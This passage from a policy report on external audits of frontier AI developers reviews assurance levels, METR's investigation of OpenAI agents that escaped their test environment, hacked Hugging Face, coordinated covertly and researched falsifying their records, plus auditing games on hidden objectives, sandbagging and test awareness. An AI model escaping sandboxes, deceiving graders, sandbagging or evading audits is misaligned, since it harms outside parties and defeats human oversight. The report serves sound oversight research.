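Most outside evaluations were still of this kind in September 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One of the most active assessors is METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models, whose developers were not involved.

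Even a good test of a product can't show what the company is doing with its other models. METR dates its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026. On the same day, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests gained administrator rights on an internal server, and at least one of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for this problem, in which an assessor reaches a correct conclusion about the most visible system and readers take it as a conclusion about the company.

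### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to prevent that misreading by showing how far an audit went and what it could still have missed. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system's outputs and chain of thought, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
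| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

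An AAL-1 auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. AAL-4 adds several audit teams that share no dependencies, partly because Brundage and colleagues want this level to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries.

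In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The cost estimates strongly support sharing audits. If four insurers each commissioned the cheapest AAL-1 audit of the same developer, they would spend $1.2 million in total and learn little about the company as a whole. They could share one AAL-2 audit for roughly the same amount. This would also take less time from the few hundred people who do this work full-time.

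### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI invited METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the incident. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike acted as OpenAI's adviser, so its work was first-party.

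According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to work on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

That report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains how the work went. The questions covered:

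- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour

The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

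The researchers were supposed to stay for two days. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR writes that the later visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. Under the original plan, it would have published conclusions based on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

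OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and one found that it could leave messages for other agents by creating folders on a shared server that supplied the agents' software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart ended up on this message board.

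The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how this grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain faked commands, all of them small experiments.

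One of METR's checks would be useful in any audit. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. VanTrieste proposed a similar comparison for citric acid, which could have exposed the fraud at PIP. Such checks work because the auditor compares two sets of records that should agree.

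The researchers' analysis was less reliable. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR says that these analysis agents made errors it didn't notice for some time, and that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious change to its code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't clearly describe this as deceptive. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. This is an extreme case of correlated misses, because the model that did the analysis had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

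METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit. Without this free use, an assessor would have had to find the money elsewhere or read far less material.

OpenAI used its right to redact. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. To help readers judge the effect of the redactions, METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR revised the structure, emphasis and tone in places.

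METR is unusually frank about the pressure it was under. It writes that it depends on good relations with companies, that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that these considerations affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argues that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. That is too strong, because Rx-360's suppliers also comment on drafts and can refuse an audit. But they can't strike out passages, and they have less say over the audit's questions.

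### What only OpenAI can say

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers the matters that METR had agreed to leave alone, and the most troubling facts about the company are in it:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but decided that they did not need to stop the test.
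- On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) led with the week it took the company to notice the breach. Both stories relied on OpenAI's account. METR did not see that account before publication, and checking it was outside METR's scope.

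OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing facts that reflect badly on it. But a bank or insurer that reads both reports will have independent evidence only about how the agents behaved. It will have to take OpenAI's word on why the company missed the warnings and whether its repairs work, the questions that matter most in deciding whether to rely on OpenAI. The reports also differ in at least one detail. METR writes that one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI writes that the agent found 14. Both may be true, for example if the agent tested only two before it posted them, but nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for reconciling the accounts.

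### Reviewing Anthropic's arguments

When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it assesses an argument rather than reconstructing events. In each report, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of a certain kind, and METR judges whether the argument holds. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could say whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

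In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A review that relies on evidence from public use can't help anyone decide whether a model is safe to release.

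A third review, in May, dealt with the risk that Anthropic's models might automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this report contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. METR also used evidence from its previous review, for which it had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages withheld from the public.

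During both 2026 reviews, Anthropic revised its report after METR's first assessment, and METR published a review of each version. For the March review, METR recommended that readers use the earlier one. Readers can therefore see what the assessor thought before the company responded, which is impossible with an Rx-360 report.

METR was freer to criticise Anthropic's arguments than to investigate OpenAI's conduct, and it criticised those arguments publicly. But it saw only what Anthropic gave it. A reviewer of documents can find a weak argument or a missing experiment, but is unlikely to discover an incident that nobody wrote down. The documents that TÜV Rheinland reviewed at PIP were in good order despite the company's fraud.

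### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators could close part of that gap. Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one that gives outsiders roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count the OpenAI investigation as the second.

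METR has also compared companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI cooperated with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. METR ran a second exercise from August to October. A team that visits several developers can notice when one lacks a safeguard that the others have. But developers might worry that the team will leak their secrets to the others.

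In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also committed to employee-like access. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes Amodei's terms, under which the evaluators would have a right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

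The case for this arrangement is strong where the risk lies inside the company. An evaluator on site can see whether staff follow up an alarm, which no test of a released model will show. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue. In a supervised room, the developer can also show evaluators sensitive material that it would never send out. And when something goes wrong, the evaluators already know the systems and have a contract, so they don't spend the first weeks negotiating.

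The critics Krywko quotes fear embedded evaluators will lose their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects them to go to Friday drinks and make friends with the people they should be criticising. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Familiarity had only a small effect in the factory records Short and colleagues studied, but those auditors came back for brief visits. Familiarity may well have more effect on people who share an office for a year.

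Chiodo also complains that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. He says auditors mainly need access to people, which supports embedding evaluators, since they would have that access.

Researchers at Transluce, another non-profit, found in August 2026 that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers were more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see better behaviour than customers do, and would have to repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

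Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The evaluators would have the final say over the text and would state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board, or to a government body if the company failed to act. The recommendations do not specify who should choose and pay the evaluators, though the evidence from Gujarat and Chile suggests that this matters a great deal.

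Embedding auditors in a developer also makes shared audits close to unavoidable. A developer can answer ten separate questionnaires, but giving ten teams desks and system access would multiply the risk of leaks. Every customer, insurer and government would therefore depend on one or two teams and on what those teams can publish.

### What companies do with the findings

An audit improves safety only if somebody acts on it. Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that developers do in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and found 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were bad news about a particular model or developer and described a possible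 hazard of a type that developers' own safety policies cover. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks.

They found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one led to binding action.

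Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that they met with silence. A company may fix a flaw quietly, to avoid drawing attention to it or admitting fault, or fix it in the next model without recording why. Many findings also came from academics who had no agreement with the company. So the share of findings that developers ignored is probably lower than 86%, perhaps much lower. But a relying party, like the researchers, can't tell a quiet repair from no repair. Rx-360's sponsors at least learn how the supplier plans to correct each problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stricter process for AI, in which the company documents each correction and the assessor then tests again, including for new problems the correction may have caused.

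Developers commit to little on this point in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies leaving out commitments that a competitor has already made. The scores measure only what companies commit to in their policies, and a company may do more than it has promised.

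Even the better policies are loosely worded on outside assessment. In the three that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible". An auditor can't report a breach of such a promise, because the company decides what is appropriate. Vague policies also make audits harder to share, because readers can't agree on what a pass means without fixed criteria.

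### First steps towards sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment. An assessor may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning, use its own methods to test the developer's claims, or supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The first two are useful to a customer, while the third is closer to hiring a consultant. If a document states only that outside experts took part, a customer can't tell which purpose they served. The Forum also acknowledges that these evaluations have no technical standards, which makes the results of different assessors difficult to compare.

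Assessors have begun to set common terms for their work. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an assessor's independence, access and openness about the engagement. These conditions help a relying party judge whether the assessor was free to do the job. AEF-1 does not specify what to test, so two assessments under it could examine quite different things. ICH Q7 does specify this for ingredient factories. The Forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers a developer's advice on designing tests.

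Governments have gone further in working together. An international network of ten government AI institutes formed in 2024. In July 2025, nine of them, including Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, announced a joint effort to evaluate AI agents. The United States, the tenth member, was not listed. Its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Tech Policy Press doubts CAISI's independence, partly because CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Joint tests help institutes learn one another's methods, as joint inspections did for drug regulators, but they save work only if an institute then skips a test it would otherwise have done.

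Several organisations already rely on results produced by others. METR judges Anthropic's arguments largely from Anthropic's own experiments, and OpenAI used METR's findings in its account of the Hugging Face incident. Thousands of firms build on frontier models but lack the means to test them for dangerous capabilities, so they rely on what the developer and its assessors have published. Insurance may make such reliance more deliberate. Brundage and colleagues cite a proposed underwriting standard from AIUC that would give better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

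A bank or government would be doing the equivalent of what a drug maker does if it canceled its own planned test after reading another party's report. Outsiders would have difficulty observing this, because the contracts are confidential and nobody has to record a test they decided not to run. EDQM kept a record of the inspections it dropped or postponed, and AI institutes could do the same with almost no effort.

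A relying party would also need to see enough of the report to judge the audit. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that only the audited company and the body that oversees the assessors receive the full report. A business customer would learn how the model performs in the customer's own setting, but would not see the developer's trade secrets. The same rule would apply to assessments for procurement or insurance. This would make developers more willing to give assessors access to their files. But the EMA expects each drug maker to evaluate the full report, and an insurer with only an extract could not do that, so it would have to trust the oversight body to notice a weak audit.

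## AI experiments: how much access an auditor needs

Most assessors still have little more access to a frontier model than its customers do. Researchers can test how much this matters by building models with known flaws, giving auditors different amounts of access and checking which auditors find the flaws.

### Trading access for queries

Disputes between auditors and developers are usually about access to the model. Goyal and colleagues point out that auditors also need data (answers to enough queries) and the computing power to analyse it. Their experiment measures how much each resource improves an audit, and whether more of one can make up for less of another.

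In place of an auditor they used a "probe", a small neural network that learns a single audit task. It receives whatever an auditor with a given level of access would see and returns a verdict, for example that a reply is a lie. The researchers followed these steps:

1. Choose a level of access, a number of queries and a size of probe.
2. Train the probe on cases with known answers, then score it on cases it has not seen.
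3. Repeat this for every combination of the three resources, with 64 runs for each.
4. Draw a line through the combinations that scored the same.

These lines are level curves, like the contour lines on a map. If one curve passes through both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can swap one combination for the other. If extra queries never move the auditor to a better curve, they can't replace access.

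A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the final answer. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the activity of the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

The probes had three tasks:

- **Fairness gap.** Estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no.
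- **Manipulated responses.** Detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The targets were 1,500 small classifiers.
- **Lies.** Decide whether a reply is a lie. The targets were four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive.

For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

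| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated responses | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Help up to about 100 per model, if the probe sees more than the answer | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

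A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor mainly needs more answers to measure it precisely. Suppose a model approves about half of each group, and the auditor counts approvals. With queries split evenly between the groups, the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points after 100 queries and one point after 10,000.

When the probe had access only to yes-or-no answers, more queries did not help it detect manipulation, because a "yes" looks the same whichever question it answers. Access to the hidden layers helped because they contain information about the input.

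Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92, so seeing that layer helped slightly more than having 2,900 extra transcripts did. The best score, 0.98, required both hidden layers and extra transcripts. How well transcripts substituted for hidden layers also depended on the model. Probes that read only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, the one case where extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A legal minimum of access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

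The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. Training on more transcripts often lowered these scores slightly, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies in their training data. An auditor doesn't know in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

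The numbers don't transfer directly to frontier audits. The small classifiers have only 865 parameters each, based on the layer sizes that Goyal and colleagues give. The probes learned from an answer key, which for the fairness task covered 1,155 other models. An auditor of a frontier developer has no such key, although a human auditor can read documents and question staff. "Computing power" here means the size of the probe, at most 200,000 parameters, not the kind of model use that METR needed at OpenAI, which was worth $400,000. In the manipulation task, the dishonest developer still handed over the real internal activity for the wrong input. A developer that forged this activity too would be harder to catch.

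### The game of the hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human auditors in an "auditing game", in which four teams investigated a model with a secret aim. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that include needless decimal places or end with a film recommendation. They trained the chat model on these documents, then trained it to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so. A user would see only odd habits, and the auditors had to work out the aim behind them.

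Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable features. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface and did not find the aim.

This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show which part mattered, because the winning teams had both the weights and the data. The data included documents that described the planted flaws, and a real flaw may leave nothing so easy to search for. Only one team lost, so a difference in skill could also explain the outcome.

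Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from a different language model and trained it harder to resist questioning. In the original game, two kinds of unusual prompt had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but both almost always failed on the rebuilt model. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the flaws, but they didn't run a new game, so they couldn't say whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

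AI agents have also played the original game. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. That is about what only four agents would achieve if their misses were independent, so either the agents tended to miss the same things or the pooling step lost some good findings.

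### When looking inside does not help

A larger comparison is less favourable to deep access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model, usually with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

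With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internal activity. Another AI wrote varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text. Tools that read or altered internal activity were less effective. They helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made little difference with models that had learned from examples.

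One reason was that the agent often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, so a skilled human might get more from the same tools. The successful tool also needs more access than a normal customer account gives, since most commercial chat services don't let users have the model continue raw text. A developer could grant this access without handing over the weights.

AuditBench counts an attempt as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so wrong accusations carry no penalty. They counted as errors in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and readings of internal activity,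 the team had classified one model correctly, two fewer than if it had judged that none were sandbagging. It had wrongly accused all three models that weren't sandbagging and missed one that was.

In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and can train a copy on a few examples and then measure it if the developer allows training. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance planted by researchers may be easier to remove than underperformance that a model develops on its own.

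### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test predicts how a model will act in ordinary use only if the model acts the same way during the test. Factories in Gujarat knew the date of an audit, so they could run their filters harder that day. A model that can recognise a test can likewise change its behaviour whenever it is tested.

AI models now commonly recognize evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was in an evaluation, or whether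 it acted differently as a result.

A small experiment suggests that some models cheat less when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invites cheating. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment and calls it "very tentative". If the result holds up, an auditor whose test is equally obvious would see about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 does without the added line.

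Access to a model's internals can reveal unstated suspicion that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used such access to look for cases where awareness of a test was linked to a specific choice. Anthropic found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which a relying party needs to know.

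An auditor who can alter a model's internal activity could try to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, then rerun the test. But such interventions can backfire. In *AuditBench*, a tool that pushed the models towards honesty lowered the auditing agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model says it thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to treat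 such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. An auditor who sees only a well-behaved model can't tell which explanation is right.

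### Whether customers get the audited model

A developer could also give the auditor different answers from those its customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found.

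Godinot and colleagues show that a dishonest provider may need to change only a few answers to pass a fairness audit. If an auditor sends 400 queries, 200 for each of two groups, and the model's fairness gap is one percentage point over the limit, the provider can pass by changing two answers.

The auditor can guard against this by secretly checking some answers through the public service, as an ordinary customer. If the auditor checks 20 of the 400 answers and the provider can't tell which, the chance of catching at least one of the two changes is about 10%. If the gap were ten points over the limit, the provider would need 20 changes and the chance would rise to about 64%. Godinot and colleagues also propose a cryptographic method in which the provider must answer a much larger set of queries without learning which ones the auditor will use. The provider then has to falsify many more answers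 to hide the same unfairness.

Their calculations concern yes-or-no classifiers. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor would need to compare many answers from each source. Other researchers are developing cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that could verify claims about a model without revealing its weights. The proofs usually need the provider's cooperation and can take a lot of computation, while the hardware requires trust in its manufacturer.

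The auditor could ask ten of the customers who share an audit to send some of the test questions from their normal accounts, which would cost them little. The developer would find these questions harder to recognise as tests than questions from the auditor's account.

### Deep access for one auditor

Deep access is expensive to host, and each extra team adds to the risk of leaks, as with embedded evaluators. A developer might therefore grant one shared auditor access that it would refuse to ten separate ones. In the lie-detection experiment, ten auditors who each collected 300 transcripts through an ordinary interface and pooled them would still score slightly lower than one auditor with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. In a fairness audit, ten auditors without deep access would lose little as long as they pooled their answers.

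None of these experiments compared shared audits with separate ones, so the case for one auditor with deep access is an inference from separate findings. Some independent testing from outside would still be useful alongside such an auditor, because the auditor's tools may detect only one kind of lie and the best tools in AuditBench did not examine the model's internals.

Researchers could test the inference on a mix of models with and without planted flaws. They would randomly assign each model either to one team with deep access or to several teams with ordinary access that pool their findings, and give both arrangements the same total working time. They would count the flaws found and the clean models wrongly reported as flawed. A separate test would have to establish whether developers would give a shared auditor more access, for example by asking several developers what access they would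 give one team and what they would give ten.

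## Laws and pledges: could one audit meet several demands?

Governments have begun to demand outside audits of frontier developers, but their timetables and terms differ. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a draft federal bill would require two a year. The EU expects outside testing of the riskiest models. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If each demand leads to a separate audit, the few hundred people who can do this work will ask the same companies much the same questions several times.

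### What each text requires

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The act defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

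California's governor approved two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. No company has to hire one. The second creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bans anyone not on it from selling the audits the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

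Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and a bill may follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers, defined much as in Illinois, to undergo an audit every six months. CAISI, the government's testing body, would license the auditors.

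The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such risk. Signatories bring in independent external evaluators before releasing one of these models, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe enough or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

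President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

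| Text | Status | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Hire an auditor every year |
| California SB 813 | Law; deadline January 2028 | A state agency | Set criteria for designating auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Law; deadline January 2029 | AI auditors | Register and pay a yearly fee |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | A legislative commission | Recommend a licensing system |
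| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | Large frontier developers | Hire a licensed auditor every six months |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Arrange outside evaluation before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The texts also differ on who counts as independent, what the auditor may see and who reads the result. Virginia's study does not yet address these points.

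| Text | Independence | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
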